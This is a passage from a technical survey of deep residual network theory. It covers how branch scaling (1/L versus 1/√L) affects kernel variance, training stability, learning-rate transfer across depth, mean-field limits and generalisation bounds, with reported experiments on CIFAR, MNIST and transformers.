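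Littwin, Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures*, calculated how much the kernel value k(x, x) varies between random initialisations. In a residual network of width m with b weight layers per branch, its variance divided by the square of its mean is, up to corrections of order 1/m, at most

exp( 5b/m + (C/m) Σ θ²/(1 + θ²) ) − 1, summed over the L layers

If θ is at most 1/√L, the sum is below 1 at any depth. A residual network can therefore be made deeper at a fixed width without its kernel varying more between random initialisations, and its number of weights grows in proportion to L. A plain network's width has to grow in proportion to L to achieve this, so its number of weights grows like L³. Littwin and colleagues confirmed the difference by drawing 5,000 random networks of width 500 at each depth. The kernel's relative variance grew exponentially with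 depth in plain networks and was nearly constant in residual ones.

A kernel that varies little between random initialisations can still change during training. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, measured both the variation and the change in convolutional networks without skip connections, with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer. They trained these networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The kernel generally changed direction more during training as the ratio of depth to channels grew, even with starting weights for which it barely varied between initialisations. With these starting weights and 256 channels, the change during training grew tenfold with depth, while the initial variation stayed almost the same.

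Littwin and colleagues' result concerns only initialisation, so it does not rule out a similar drift in residual networks. Yu and colleagues' bound on the kernel's distance from its limit holds throughout training and for all inputs at once, but it shrinks only like m^(−1/12)√(log m) as the width m grows. Halving the bound requires a network about 4,000 times wider, even ignoring the logarithm.

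## How the size of the residual branches decides what depth contributes

At infinite width, a very deep residual network with θ = 1/L has the same kernel as a single layer. The bounds in Frei and colleagues' proof suggest something similar at finite width. Depth appears harmless in their theorem mainly because the middle layers contribute so little. Larger branches contribute more, but they need a different proof and a different architecture.

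### What the middle layers do when θ is of order 1/L

Because a middle layer moves only about θτ and its effect on the output carries a second factor θ, all the middle layers together change the output by at most order

θ² L τ√m, which is τ√m/L at θ = 1/L

whereas the first or last hidden layer alone can change it by order τ√m. At θ = 0.0035/L, the value Frei and colleagues' constants require, training the middle layers of a 1,000-layer network has about one 80-millionth of the effect of training the first.

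The proof doesn't need even this small contribution. Its lower bound on the gradient comes only from the last hidden layer, so the proof would also work if the middle layers stayed at their random starting values throughout training. It also works at θ = 0, where the middle layers drop out and leave a network with two hidden layers. Since the guarantee is the same in all these cases, it can't show that a network with a hundred hidden layers predicts better than one with two. Skip connections do let Frei and colleagues "essentially ignore the depth as a complicating factor", as they write, but the small θ also removes most of what depth could contribute.

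The middle layers add little information at initialisation too. Let u be the vector of length one whose m entries are all equal. For an incoming signal x, the average of a ReLU branch's output over the random weights is (‖x‖/√π)u, which points the same way for every input. The rest of the output has length of about 0.83‖x‖ and a random direction. Over L layers the parts along u add up in proportion to θL, while the random parts partly cancel and grow only like θ√L. At θ = 1/L and large width, the signal after the middle layers is

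x_L ≈ x_1 + 0.69u + r, where r has length of about 1/√L

Signals have nearly the same length for all inputs, so the branches' outputs for different inputs differ only in r. The length of r is about 0.1 at 100 layers and 0.01 at 10,000. The common vector makes different inputs harder to tell apart. For two perpendicular inputs, the angle between the signals falls from about 71 degrees after the first layer to about 46 degrees after the middle layers, however many middle layers there are.

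### Convergence with branches of size 1/√L

If θ is 1/√L, then θ²L is 1, and the middle layers together can change the output about as much as the first layer does. Zhang and colleagues, in their convergence theorem for residual networks with the squared loss, showed that gradient descent can still reach any small training error with branches nearly this large. Their middle layers apply the ReLU after the addition:

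x_l = σ(x_{l−1} + θW_l x_{l−1})

The theorem holds for θ up to a constant divided by √L log m. Ignoring logarithms, larger branches multiply the width required at θ of order 1/L by

max((θL)^14, 1)

At θ = 1/√L this factor is L⁷, or 10¹⁴ for 100 layers. The number of gradient steps doesn't depend on depth in either case.

The entire L⁷ factor comes from units that switch on or off. Let ω be the distance that the last hidden layer may move. Zhang and colleagues allow each middle layer to move only θω, in line with its smaller gradient. The curvature term in their semi-smoothness inequality contains θ²L, so it stays bounded at any depth. The term from the switches is proportional to ω^(1/3)(θL)^(7/3), so it stays small only if ω shrinks like (θL)^(−7). The distance that training needs falls like 1/√m, where m is the width, so m must grow like ω^(−2), or (θL)^14. The proof counts the switches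 in the worst case, so larger branches could need much less width than this.

The harder part was to show that signals stay bounded. The triangle inequality gives a bound of (1 + 2.83/√L)^L on the product of the layers, which is about 7 × 10^10 at 100 layers and 10^121 at 10,000. This allows for the possibility that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can, but independent random matrices are extremely unlikely to do so. For a signal h of length one, a layer multiplies the squared length by at most

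1 + 2θ⟨h, W_l h⟩ + θ²‖W_l h‖²

because the ReLU after the addition can only shorten the vector. The signal h depends on the earlier matrices but not on W_l. Whatever happened in earlier layers, the term with a single θ is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and variance 8θ²/m. A sum of such terms is a martingale, a random sequence whose next step has mean zero given the past. Over L layers its standard deviation is θ√(8L/m), or 0.028 for θ = 1/√L and a width of 10,000. The terms with θ² add up to about 2θ²L = 2. By the inequality log(1 + z) ≤ z, the squared length typically grows by a factor of at most about e², and the length by about 2.7, at any depth.

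Zhang and colleagues extend this to all directions with a net of m-dimensional vectors. The number of points in the net grows exponentially with m, but the chance of failure at each point is of order exp(−cm/(θ²L)), so the total chance of failure over the net is small if θ²L is below a suitable constant.

They also proved that θ cannot be much larger. If θ is at least L^(−1/2+c) for some c > 0, the average squared length of the last signal exceeds L^(2c). They then trained networks of width 128 and depths from 3 to 1,000 on MNIST digits. With θ = 1/L and θ = 1/√L, even the deepest networks trained well, and depth hardly affected how fast they trained. With θ = L^(−1/4), the training loss exploded at 30 layers and above.

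### Why the larger scale does not transfer to Frei and colleagues' network

The martingale argument fails for the network of Frei and colleagues because its branch outputs are never negative. The term linear in θ becomes 2θ⟨h, σ(W_lᵀh)⟩, which has a positive mean in every middle layer, so these terms no longer cancel. They cause the growth like exp(0.56√L) calculated earlier for θ = 1/√L, so the theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not carry over to this architecture.

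Branches whose outputs average to zero avoid this growth. One way to get a zero average is to subtract the mean from each branch's output. Another is to put a random matrix after the ReLU, as in Huang and colleagues' network and the one in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023).

With such a branch, a version of Frei and colleagues' theorem for θ near 1/√L seems plausible. At initialisation, the random branches would hardly disturb the direction that separates the classes after the first layer. The width would probably have to grow as a power of the depth again, because of the switches. The simple argument that signals cannot fade would no longer apply, because it requires non-negative branches.

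### Large-depth limits at initialisation

Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, worked out what happens to random residual networks of fixed width as depth grows. Their branches end in a matrix V_l with independent entries that are symmetric around zero. Let θ = L^(−a). The relative change ‖x_L − x_0‖/‖x_0‖ from the first signal to the last has three possible limits:

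| Scaling | Limit of the relative change | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| a > 1/2 | 0 | The residual layers act as the identity |
| a = 1/2 | A random value of constant size | Random but stable |
| a < 1/2 | Infinity | Signals explode |

The same thresholds apply to the gradients sent backwards through the layers. They arise because a mean-zero branch adds between ½θ² and θ² times the current squared length on average, so the total growth depends on θ²L. For θ = 1/L and 1,000 layers, a bound limits the relative change to 20% with probability 95%. At θ = 1/√L, the signal grew by a factor between 1.21 and 1.34 in half of 10,000 random networks of depth 1,000 and width 100.

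*Stable ResNet* also considers scaling factors that decrease from layer to layer, quickly enough that the sum of their squares stays finite. Adding more layers then does not shrink the early branches.

An expansion by Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, helps to explain what is lost at small θ. Multiplying out the product of the layers gives a sum over all paths through the network, where a path either passes through a given branch or skips it. There are L(L − 1)/2 paths through exactly two branches, each with a factor θ². If the branches are random with mean zero and preserve length on average, the contributions of different paths add up like independent random numbers. All paths through k branches together then have a typical length of about (θ²L)^(k/2)/√(k!). For 100 layers this gives:

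| Branches on the path | θ = 1/L | θ = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.4 |

At θ = 1/L, a random network contains almost no compositions of one branch with another, although such compositions are the reason for making a network deep.

Marion and colleagues show, for a simple version of the network, that as L tends to infinity with θ = 1/√L, the signal follows a continuous path driven by random noise, described by a stochastic differential equation. If the weights instead vary smoothly with depth, the contributions of neighbouring layers add up without cancelling. The critical scale is then 1/L, and the limit is an ordinary differential equation, with no noise.

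Trained networks may fit neither description. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) examined weights after stochastic gradient descent. They found a different ordinary differential equation, a stochastic differential equation, or neither, depending on features such as the smoothness of the activation function. From this work, Marion and colleagues cite an exponent a of about 0.7, which lies between the two critical scales.

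### Training makes the layers' contributions add up

The initial weights of different layers are independent, but their updates are not, because all layers respond to the same errors. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, built a theory of depth on this difference. Suppose that θ = L^(−a) and that training changes each layer's weights by an amount proportional to L^(−b). The random initial contributions of the branches add up to about √L · L^(−a). The contributions of the updates point in similar directions and add up to

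L · L^(−a) · L^(−b) = L^(1−a−b)

The network is therefore stable at initialisation only if a ≥ 1/2. As depth grows, training blows up if a + b < 1, and the effect of training the residual layers vanishes if a + b > 1. Both the initial weights and the updates remain stable when a + b = 1 and a is between 1/2 and 1.

Gradient descent with the same step size in every layer gives b = a, because the gradients contain a factor θ. In the theorem of Frei and colleagues, both exponents are 1, so the updates to the middle layers contribute L^(−1), the share calculated above. At the largest scale that Zhang and colleagues allow, both exponents are 1/2, ignoring a factor of log m, and the contribution does not shrink with depth.

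Frei and colleagues' proof would also allow a network with θ = 1/L to satisfy a + b = 1 if the middle layers had a step size L times as large. A middle layer would then move by up to order τ, like the outer layers, and stay inside the neighbourhood. The middle layers would contribute as much to the change in the output as the first layer. The required width and the weighted distance h, which controls the linearisation error, would grow by at most a constant factor. But the bound on test error would not improve, and the network would still be close to its linear approximation.

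Yang and colleagues recommend a = b = 1/2, which they call Depth-μP. It extends μP (maximal update parameterisation), a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rate (step size) to the width so that hidden representations change substantially during training. When a is above 1/2, neighbouring layers have almost the same output, so much of the depth is redundant. Yang and colleagues used Depth-μP to train networks with thousands of residual layers and one weight matrix per branch, and the best learning rate for a shallow network also suited deeper ones.

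### Branches with several weight matrices

Most practical branches contain at least two weight matrices. This includes those of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Yang and colleagues found that for such branches Depth-μP performed worse and the best learning rate shifted with depth. They concluded that no choice of exponents avoids the problem. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, disagree. They argue for a = 1 and illustrate why with a network that has a single unit per layer:

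x_l = x_{l−1} + L^(−a) W_l^(2) W_l^(1) x_{l−1}

For the updates to add up to a constant, each weight has to change by order L^(a−1). Changing one weight while the other keeps its old value alters the layer's output by order L^(−a) · L^(a−1) = 1/L. The product of the two changes contributes L^(−a) · L^(2a−2) = L^(a−2), which is smaller by a factor of L^(a−1). At a = 1/2 and 100 layers, this factor is 0.1, and it tends to zero as depth grows. Each branch then acts as if linear in its own weights, even though the network as a whole may change a great deal. The product remains as important as the linear part only at a = 1.

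Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, reach the same division by comparing matrix norms. With one matrix per branch, θ can be at most of order 1/√L. With two or more, the product of θ and the norms of the branch's matrices must be of order 1/L, including when some or all of those matrices are replaced by their updates. For weights of normal size, this means θ of order 1/L. They derive this for one gradient step in a linear network, and need extra assumptions to extend it to non-linear networks and longer training. In experiments with transformers like GPT-2, the rule for several matrices gave stable training and a transferable learning rate, while Depth-μP and unscaled branches often failed.

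Dey and colleagues' rule, CompleteP, multiplies each branch by a constant divided by L and keeps the learning rate of Adam the same as depth grows. Adam is an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so the factor θ in the gradient does not shrink its steps. In tests on transformers with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens (word pieces), the best learning rate and the best size of the initial weights stayed the same at all depths with CompleteP, but not with θ proportional to 1/√L or with unscaled branches.

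They then compared models of different depths, each with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding layers and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The compute figures show how much less computation each method needs than a model with unscaled branches to reach the same loss.

| | Unscaled branches (μP) | θ proportional to 1/√L | θ proportional to 1/L (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
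| Validation loss, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Compute saved, 32 layers | 0% | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| Compute saved, 179 layers | 0% | −23.7% | 34.4% |
| Average accuracy on language tasks, 32 layers | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Average accuracy on language tasks, 179 layers | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

CompleteP was best at both depths, and its advantage was larger in the deeper model. But the 179-layer model with CompleteP still had a higher loss than the 32-layer model with unscaled branches. At this model size, correct scaling reduced the extra loss from great depth but did not make such depth worthwhile. Validation loss depends on both how well the model fits its training data and how well it generalises, so these figures do not show that CompleteP reduces the generalisation gap.

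### Learning rates that transfer across depth

*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/L rule to other optimisers. It uses the same product bound as Frei and colleagues to limit the curvature of the loss, which determines how large a step can safely be. In the second derivative of the network's output with respect to the weights, the L terms that involve one layer twice are each of order 1/L, and the roughly L² terms that involve two different layers are each of order 1/L². Each group therefore sums to a constant, so greater depth does not force a smaller step.

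This argument holds for networks of any width and any weights of bounded size, including trained weights that are correlated across layers, to which the martingale argument no longer applies directly. It requires branches with two continuous derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. It gives only an upper bound, so it shows that 1/L is sufficient but does not rule out larger branches.

Wong and colleagues tested GPT-2 models of width 256 at seven depths from 2 to 128. With the optimisers Muon and MOGA, which use matrix norms to measure the size of an update, the same learning rate was best at every depth. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the best learning rate fell in the deepest models. Dey and colleagues saw no such shift with AdamW over the same range of depths, but they also adjusted a small constant in AdamW's formula as depth grew.

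In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) derive a learning rate proportional to L^(a−1) for Scion, a related optimiser that can also keep the weight matrices within a fixed norm. At a = 1 this rate does not depend on depth, as with Adam. They observed learning rate transfer across depth in language transformers, image transformers trained on ImageNet, and fully connected image networks trained on CIFAR-10.

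Whether learning rates can also transfer at θ = 1/√L remains disputed. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, point to a 2025 study by Mlodozeniec and colleagues that found transfer at both scales, contrary to Dey and colleagues. They regard transfer at 1/L as uncontested, although neighbouring layers may be redundant there. Their experiments support the 1/L rule in transformers that rescale every signal to length one, where signals could not grow even if the branches were unscaled.

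A scale that makes training predictable need not give the best accuracy on new data. Dherin and Munn trained residual networks with thousands of layers and no normalisation at θ = 1/L, but these networks had lower test accuracy than normalised ones. Changing θ to 1/√L kept training stable and closed much or all of the gap. One possible reason is that smaller branches need a larger learning rate under plain gradient descent, so a comparison at a fixed rate would favour 1/√L. Dherin and Munn recommend tuning θ, starting from 1/√L.

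## Guarantees for residual networks whose weights move far from initialisation

A network that stays close to its linear approximation can only combine features fixed by its random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, point out that residual networks reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best kernel method they cite, which uses random features, reaches 85%. They prove that for some tasks, a small residual network needs far fewer examples than any kernel method.

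### A task that defeats every kernel

The functions to be learned have the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x))

F maps the d input numbers to k numbers, G maps k numbers to k numbers, and α is a small positive constant. The base part F is simple and makes up most of H, while the composite part αG(F(x)) is smaller and more complicated.

In the hardest version, the input is a vector of d random signs z_1, …, z_d, scaled to length one, and F picks out k of them. Each output of H is one of these k signs plus α times the product of all k. To learn H, a method has to find the k relevant signs and then learn their product.

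Let P be the number of ways to choose k signs out of d. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if the number of examples n is at most P/1000, then for at least 99% of these choices every kernel method has an expected squared error above α²/16. For d = 1,000 and k = 4, this bound holds even with 41 million examples. The theorem covers the neural tangent kernel of any architecture, including very deep residual networks.

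The reason is that a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, x_i), one for each training example. These functions do not depend on which signs matter, so all possible predictors lie in the same space of at most n dimensions. The P different products are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes, so the squared lengths of their projections onto this space add up to at most n. If n is at most P/1000, the space captures on average at most 0.1% of a product's squared length, so it captures more than 10% for at most one product in a hundred. The single signs in F add only d dimensions. The argument holds even if someone who knows H chooses the weights in the sum.

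In Frei and colleagues' theorem, the same difficulty appears as a tiny margin γ. When the label is the product of k of the d input signs, no reference function can have a margin above 1/√(2P), because the random ReLU features' average squared value of 1/2 is shared among all P such products. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, γ is at most 0.0000035, and the required number of examples, of order γ^(−8), exceeds 10^43.

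### How a residual network learns the task in stages

The network of Allen-Zhu and Li has two blocks:

h(x) = Aσ(Wx + b_1)

f(x) = h(x) + Aσ(Vh(x) + b_2)

The skip connection carries h(x) to the output, and the second block adds a correction that depends on x only through h(x). Training changes W, V and the biases, while A keeps its random starting values.

Stochastic gradient descent uses each example once. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for any distribution of inputs, a wide enough network reaches an expected squared error of ε with a number of examples of order

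C_F²/ε²

for any ε down to about (αC_G)⁴. The quantities C_F and C_G measure how large and how irregular F and G are, each taken separately. Earlier guarantees depended on the complexity of the combined function G(F(x)), which can be much larger. If F consists of two linear functions and G is a polynomial of degree 10, the residual network needs a number of examples of order d, compared with order d^10 in those earlier results.

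For the task with k hidden signs, the number of examples is of order k²d/α⁸, and the remaining error is α⁴ times a factor that depends only on k. With α = d^(−0.1) and constant k, the number of examples is of order d^1.8, whereas a kernel method needs order d^k. This comparison describes growth rates and does not apply to networks of practical size, because α = d^(−0.1) falls to 0.1 only when d reaches ten billion.

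The fourth power of α comes from learning in two stages. The first block cannot represent the composite part efficiently, so it learns F with an error of order α. The second block applies αG to this approximation of F. Multiplying by α reduces the error from order α to order α², which is α⁴ when squared.

The skip connection makes this order of learning possible because it passes h(x) directly to the output. Training can therefore remove most of the loss by making h(x) resemble F(x), before the second block has learned anything useful. The second block then has to learn G as a function of k numbers instead of d. The two blocks must still train together, because if the first were trained alone and then frozen, its error of order α might be hard or even impossible for the second to correct.

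The proof still keeps the weights fairly close to their starting values. For a fixed input to a block, few of its units switch on or off during training, so each block is nearly linear in its own weights. But the second block's input starts near zero and ends up close to F(x), so the features it computes from x change completely. The network goes beyond kernel methods because it composes two nearly linear blocks whose weights both change.

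Because each training example is new, the theorem proves optimisation and generalisation together. It does not cover very deep networks, because the network always has three layers. The error also cannot fall below order α⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a follow-up work removes this limit and extends the idea to more layers. In that work, training the second block also improves what the first block has learned.

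An experiment tested the idea on inputs of 30 random signs. F multiplied the signs in 15 pairs, and G multiplied four of the results, with α = 0.3. A method that learns F perfectly but nothing of the composite part has a squared error of 1.35. With 500 examples and all layers trained, only the three-layer residual network got below this error. Two kernel methods and plain networks with two and three layers did not, even after a search over widths, learning rates and weight decay. When the base part was smaller than the composite part, the residual network also failed.

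The plain networks' failure suggests that the skip connection matters, but the task was built to suit a residual network. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a separation between residual networks and kernels, but not between residual and plain networks.

### Many small units and continuous depth

A different theory lets the weights move a constant distance however wide the network is. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Overparameterization of deep ResNet*, study

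x_{l+1} = x_l + (1/(mL)) Σ f(x_l, w_{l,j}), summed over j = 1, …, m

Here f(x, w) is the output of one unit with weights w, for example uσ(aᵀx + b), where w consists of the vectors u and a and the number b. The signal x_l always has d entries, so the width m is now the number of units in each residual branch. Each branch averages the outputs of its units, and the residual scaling factor is θ = 1/L.

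The branch averages its units' outputs, so if each output changes by δ, the branch's output changes by at most δ. A noticeable change in the branch therefore requires a noticeable change in its units. With the 1/√m factor usual for the neural tangent kernel, changes of only about 1/√m per unit would be enough.

As L grows, the position l/L of a layer becomes a continuous time t between 0 and 1, and the steps of size 1/L become a differential equation. As m grows, individual units stop mattering and only the distribution ρ(w, t) of weights at each depth counts:

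dx/dt = ∫ f(x, w) ρ(w, t) dw

This is the mean-field limit, named after a method in physics that replaces many interacting particles by their average effect.

Because the weights here change smoothly with depth, the layers' contributions add up instead of partly cancelling as they do in random networks. In *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2020) multiply out the layers and find (L choose k) terms that pass through k branches, each with a factor 1/L^k. If each branch has an effect of size one, then at 100 layers the paths through two branches together contribute 0.495, compared with about 0.007 in a random network with θ = 1/L. Paths through three branches contribute 0.16, and the contribution from paths through k branches falls off like 1/k!. Lu and colleagues therefore describe a deep residual network as close to an ensemble of shallow ones, although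 paths through more than one branch are no longer negligible, as they were in the random network.

### What the mean-field proofs establish about training

Let p(x, t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal at depth t. A unit with weights w at that depth moves downhill on the surface

Φ(w, t) = E_x [ p(x, t)ᵀ f(x_t, w) ]

where x_t is the signal at depth t for the input x. All units at one depth share this surface, and it changes as they move. With s for training time, the distribution of the weights follows

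∂ρ/∂s = ∇_w · (ρ ∇_w Φ)

This equation records that every unit moves down the slope of Φ and that no units appear or disappear.

Lu and colleagues use it to study where training can get stuck. p changes by at most a bounded fraction per unit of depth going backwards through the network, so it can shrink by at most a constant factor. If the loss is positive, p is therefore nonzero at every depth. This is the continuous version of Frei and colleagues' bound on the product of layers, but here it stops gradients from vanishing.

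Frei and colleagues also needed a margin, to prevent different examples' gradients from cancelling. Lu and colleagues instead assume that combinations of units can approximate any function. Two different signals never merge under the differential equation, so some combination of units at depth t approximates −p(x, t) for all inputs at once. Whenever the loss is positive, giving these units slightly more weight in ρ lowers it, so no distribution with positive loss is a local minimum.

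However, gradient descent can only move existing units, not add new ones where they would help, and it stops if they all sit at flat points of Φ. Lu and colleagues rule this out with two more assumptions. The first is that multiplying a unit's weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a power of c. The second is that, at the end of training, there are units in every direction of weight space, at every depth. Φ is then flat everywhere, so the loss must be zero, because otherwise a better distribution would exist and Φ could not be flat everywhere. They don't prove that training converges to such a state, and they leave the step from infinitely many blocks to a finite network for future work.

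Ding and colleagues supply that step for smooth activation functions. For any fixed length of training, the loss of the finite network stays within ε of the loss in the limit, with probability at least 1 − η, if

m > C/(ε²η) and L > C/ε

Making ε ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many units per layer and ten times as many layers. Unlike most near-initialisation theorems, these conditions do not require the width to grow with the depth. Greater depth helps, since it brings the network closer to the differential equation. But Ding and colleagues do not specify how C depends on the length of training, so the conditions give no usable network size.

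To show that the loss approaches zero, they assume that the distribution of weights converges and that, at some depth, the final distribution covers all possible weights. They concede that both conditions are hard to justify, and they can verify them only in very restrictive examples. They also add a penalty on large weights that decays exponentially during training.

The starting weights also differ from those used in practice. Ding and colleagues draw m continuous paths through the layers and take each layer's weights from them, so neighbouring layers start out almost identical. The usual initialisation draws random weights independently for each layer, which breaks this continuity.

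Both mean-field theorems concern only optimisation, so neither bounds a generalisation gap. They define the loss as an average over a whole distribution of inputs, and Ding and colleagues assume that this distribution has a bounded density, which rules out a finite training set. Gradient descent on such a loss would need unlimited data.

Lu and colleagues also used the theory to design a training method. They give each residual block a trainable position t, use the distance between neighbouring positions as its residual scaling factor, and sort the blocks after every update. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the test error of a 20-layer network from 8.75% to 8.19% and that of a 110-layer network from 6.37% to 6.10%. All eight architectures they tried, six on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, improved by less than one percentage point. The theorem does not cover these networks because they were finite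 and used batch normalisation.

### Generalisation bounds for discretised differential equations

Another line of work starts from the same differential equation but bounds the generalisation gap without tracking how the weights change during training, so the bound can apply even when they end up far from their starting values.

Marion published a result of this kind in 2023, as described in the 2026 paper on compatible bounds by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote the kernel comparison). Marion's result covers both the differential equation and residual networks with scaled branches, but it requires the weights of neighbouring layers to differ by at most order 1/L, and its bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Huang and colleagues improve the rate to n^(−1/2), and for finite networks they do not require neighbouring layers to be similar.

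Their network is

x_0 = σ(Ux + a)

x_{l+1} = x_l + (T/L) [ W_l σ(V_l x_l + b_l) + c_l ], for l = 0, …, L − 1

with a fixed number T, so that θ = T/L. The absolute values in each row of every weight matrix may add up to at most B, and no entry of a bias vector may exceed B. The loss must be continuous and must not change too quickly with the output.

Depth disappears from the bound in much the same way as from the product of layers. Let R_l be the Rademacher complexity of one coordinate of the signal after l layers. For ReLU units, one more layer gives at most

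R_{l+1} ≤ (1 + 2TB²/L) R_l + (T/L) B(1 + 2B)/√n

Over L layers the factors multiply to at most exp(2TB²), and the added terms are L contributions of size 1/L. For k outputs and d inputs, the main term in the bound on the gap is

2√2 k κ B ( R√(2 log(2d)) + 1 + T(1 + 2B) ) exp(2TB²) / √n

where κ limits how fast the loss changes and R limits the size of the inputs and labels.

Huang and colleagues subtract a further term that depends on the activation function and can depend on depth. It is zero for the ReLU and positive for functions that output zero over an interval around zero, but its exact size is hard to calculate. They obtain the same main term for the differential equation. To do this, they show that a network with L layers stays within order 1/√L of the continuous solution if the weights change smoothly enough with t, and then let L go to infinity.

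The bound has an exponential factor because it allows all weights of a given size. For inputs and labels of length one (so R = 2), 3,072 input numbers, ten outputs, 50,000 examples, B = 1, κ = 1 and T = 6, the main term is about 560,000, for a loss that might lie between 0 and 1. Practical weights make the term much larger. In a square matrix of width m with the Gaussian starting weights of Frei and colleagues, the absolute values in a row add up to about 1.13√m. For m = 1,000 this gives B ≈ 36, and even with T = 1 the exponent 2TB² is about 2,500. The exponent grows in proportion to the width of the layers through B, although the width does not appear in the formula. Frei and colleagues avoid this because they measure distance from the random starting weights, which do not affect the complexity of their family.

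Huang and colleagues list one earlier bound that depends on the trained weights instead of a fixed limit. E, Ma and Wang (2020) add up the absolute weights along all paths through the network, and their bound does not otherwise depend on depth. This sum can be small if training produces small branches, but its value is known only after training.

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows that gradient descent can fail to find a good network in a family defined by the size of the weights. Each input was a list of d random signs, and its label was the product of six of them. Two-layer networks with small weights can represent this product well, and a Rademacher bound guarantees that such a network generalises from a number of examples of order d, if training finds it. At d = 40, networks with small weights and a test error near 0.01 exist. Stochastic gradient descent with 5,000 examples never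 reached a test error below 0.69, even after a search over learning rates, weight decay and widths up to 100,000.

### Tests at several depths

Huang and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each network had four groups of L layers. With T = 6 they used L = 3, 6, 12 and 24, and with T = 8 they used L = 4, 8, 16 and 32. They measured the gap as the test loss minus the training loss.

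The gap did not increase with depth on any of the three datasets. Throughout training, the gap at L = 12 was close to that at L = 24, and the gap at L = 16 was close to that at L = 32, as expected if the networks were approaching a common limit. The gap fell roughly as 1/√n as the training set size n grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images, most clearly on the two CIFAR datasets. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

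| Dataset and training images | T = 6, L = 6 | T = 6, L = 24 | T = 8, L = 8 | T = 8, L = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 10,000 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| SVHN, 50,000 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 49.2 | 53.4 | 49.2 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 74.5 |

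Quadrupling the number of layers made no difference on SVHN but raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about four points with 10,000 images. A bound that is the same at every depth is compatible with this improvement but cannot explain it. The experiments support the predicted stability and the rate in n, but the measured gaps are far smaller than the bound.

Huang and colleagues also replaced a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, with a version that outputs zero over an interval with trainable endpoints. The generalisation gap tended to be smaller with the new function, in line with the term they subtract.

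### A bound computed along the training trajectory

Instead of fixing a region of weights in advance, one can follow the path that training takes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, do this for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their starting point is an exact identity. Write z for an example with its label, ℓ(w, z) for its loss under weights w, and w_t for the weights at time t. By the chain rule,

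dℓ(w_t, z)/dt = −(1/n) Σ ⟨∇ℓ(w_t, z), ∇ℓ(w_t, z_i)⟩

Adding this up over the whole of training gives

ℓ(w_T, z) = ℓ(w_0, z) − (1/n) Σ K_T(z, z_i)

where K_T(z, z′) is the integral of ⟨∇ℓ(w_t, z), ∇ℓ(w_t, z′)⟩ from time 0 to time T, the end of training. This loss path kernel resembles the neural tangent kernel, but it uses the gradients of the loss and follows them as the weights move. The formula therefore holds however far they travel.

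Standard bounds for kernel methods do not apply directly, because the kernel depends on the training set. Chen and colleagues show that replacing a single example changes the weights by at most order 1/n after a fixed training time, so different training sets usually lead to similar kernels. The family of functions that training can reach is then small, and with high probability the generalisation gap is at most

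Γ + ε_T + 3√(log(4n/δ)/(2n))

The main term is

Γ = (2/n) √(L_S(w_0) − L_S(w_T)) √( Σ ∫ ‖∇ℓ(w_t, z_i)‖² dt )

The first square root contains the fall in the training loss. The second contains the squared gradient for each training example, integrated over training time and summed over the examples. If the loss falls by 0.5 and the integral averages 100 per example, then Γ ≈ 0.06 for 50,000 examples. A network that fits its data quickly has small gradients for most of training and therefore a small Γ.

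For a fixed kernel and labels ±1, Γ reduces to the same form as Arora and colleagues' bound, √(yᵀH^(−1)y/n), up to a constant. Γ can also reflect feature learning. Chen and colleagues consider labels that depend on a Gaussian input only through its projection onto one unknown direction. If this dependence is a polynomial of degree p, kernel methods need on the order of d^p examples. For a specially trained two-layer network, Γ tends to zero once n is well above d^(s/2+2), where s ≤ p is the lowest degree in the polynomial's expansion in a standard basis. For p = 10 and s = 2, this is d^10 for kernel methods and d³ for the bound on Γ. Chen and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that training finds the direction, and that proof needs more examples than the bound on Γ does.

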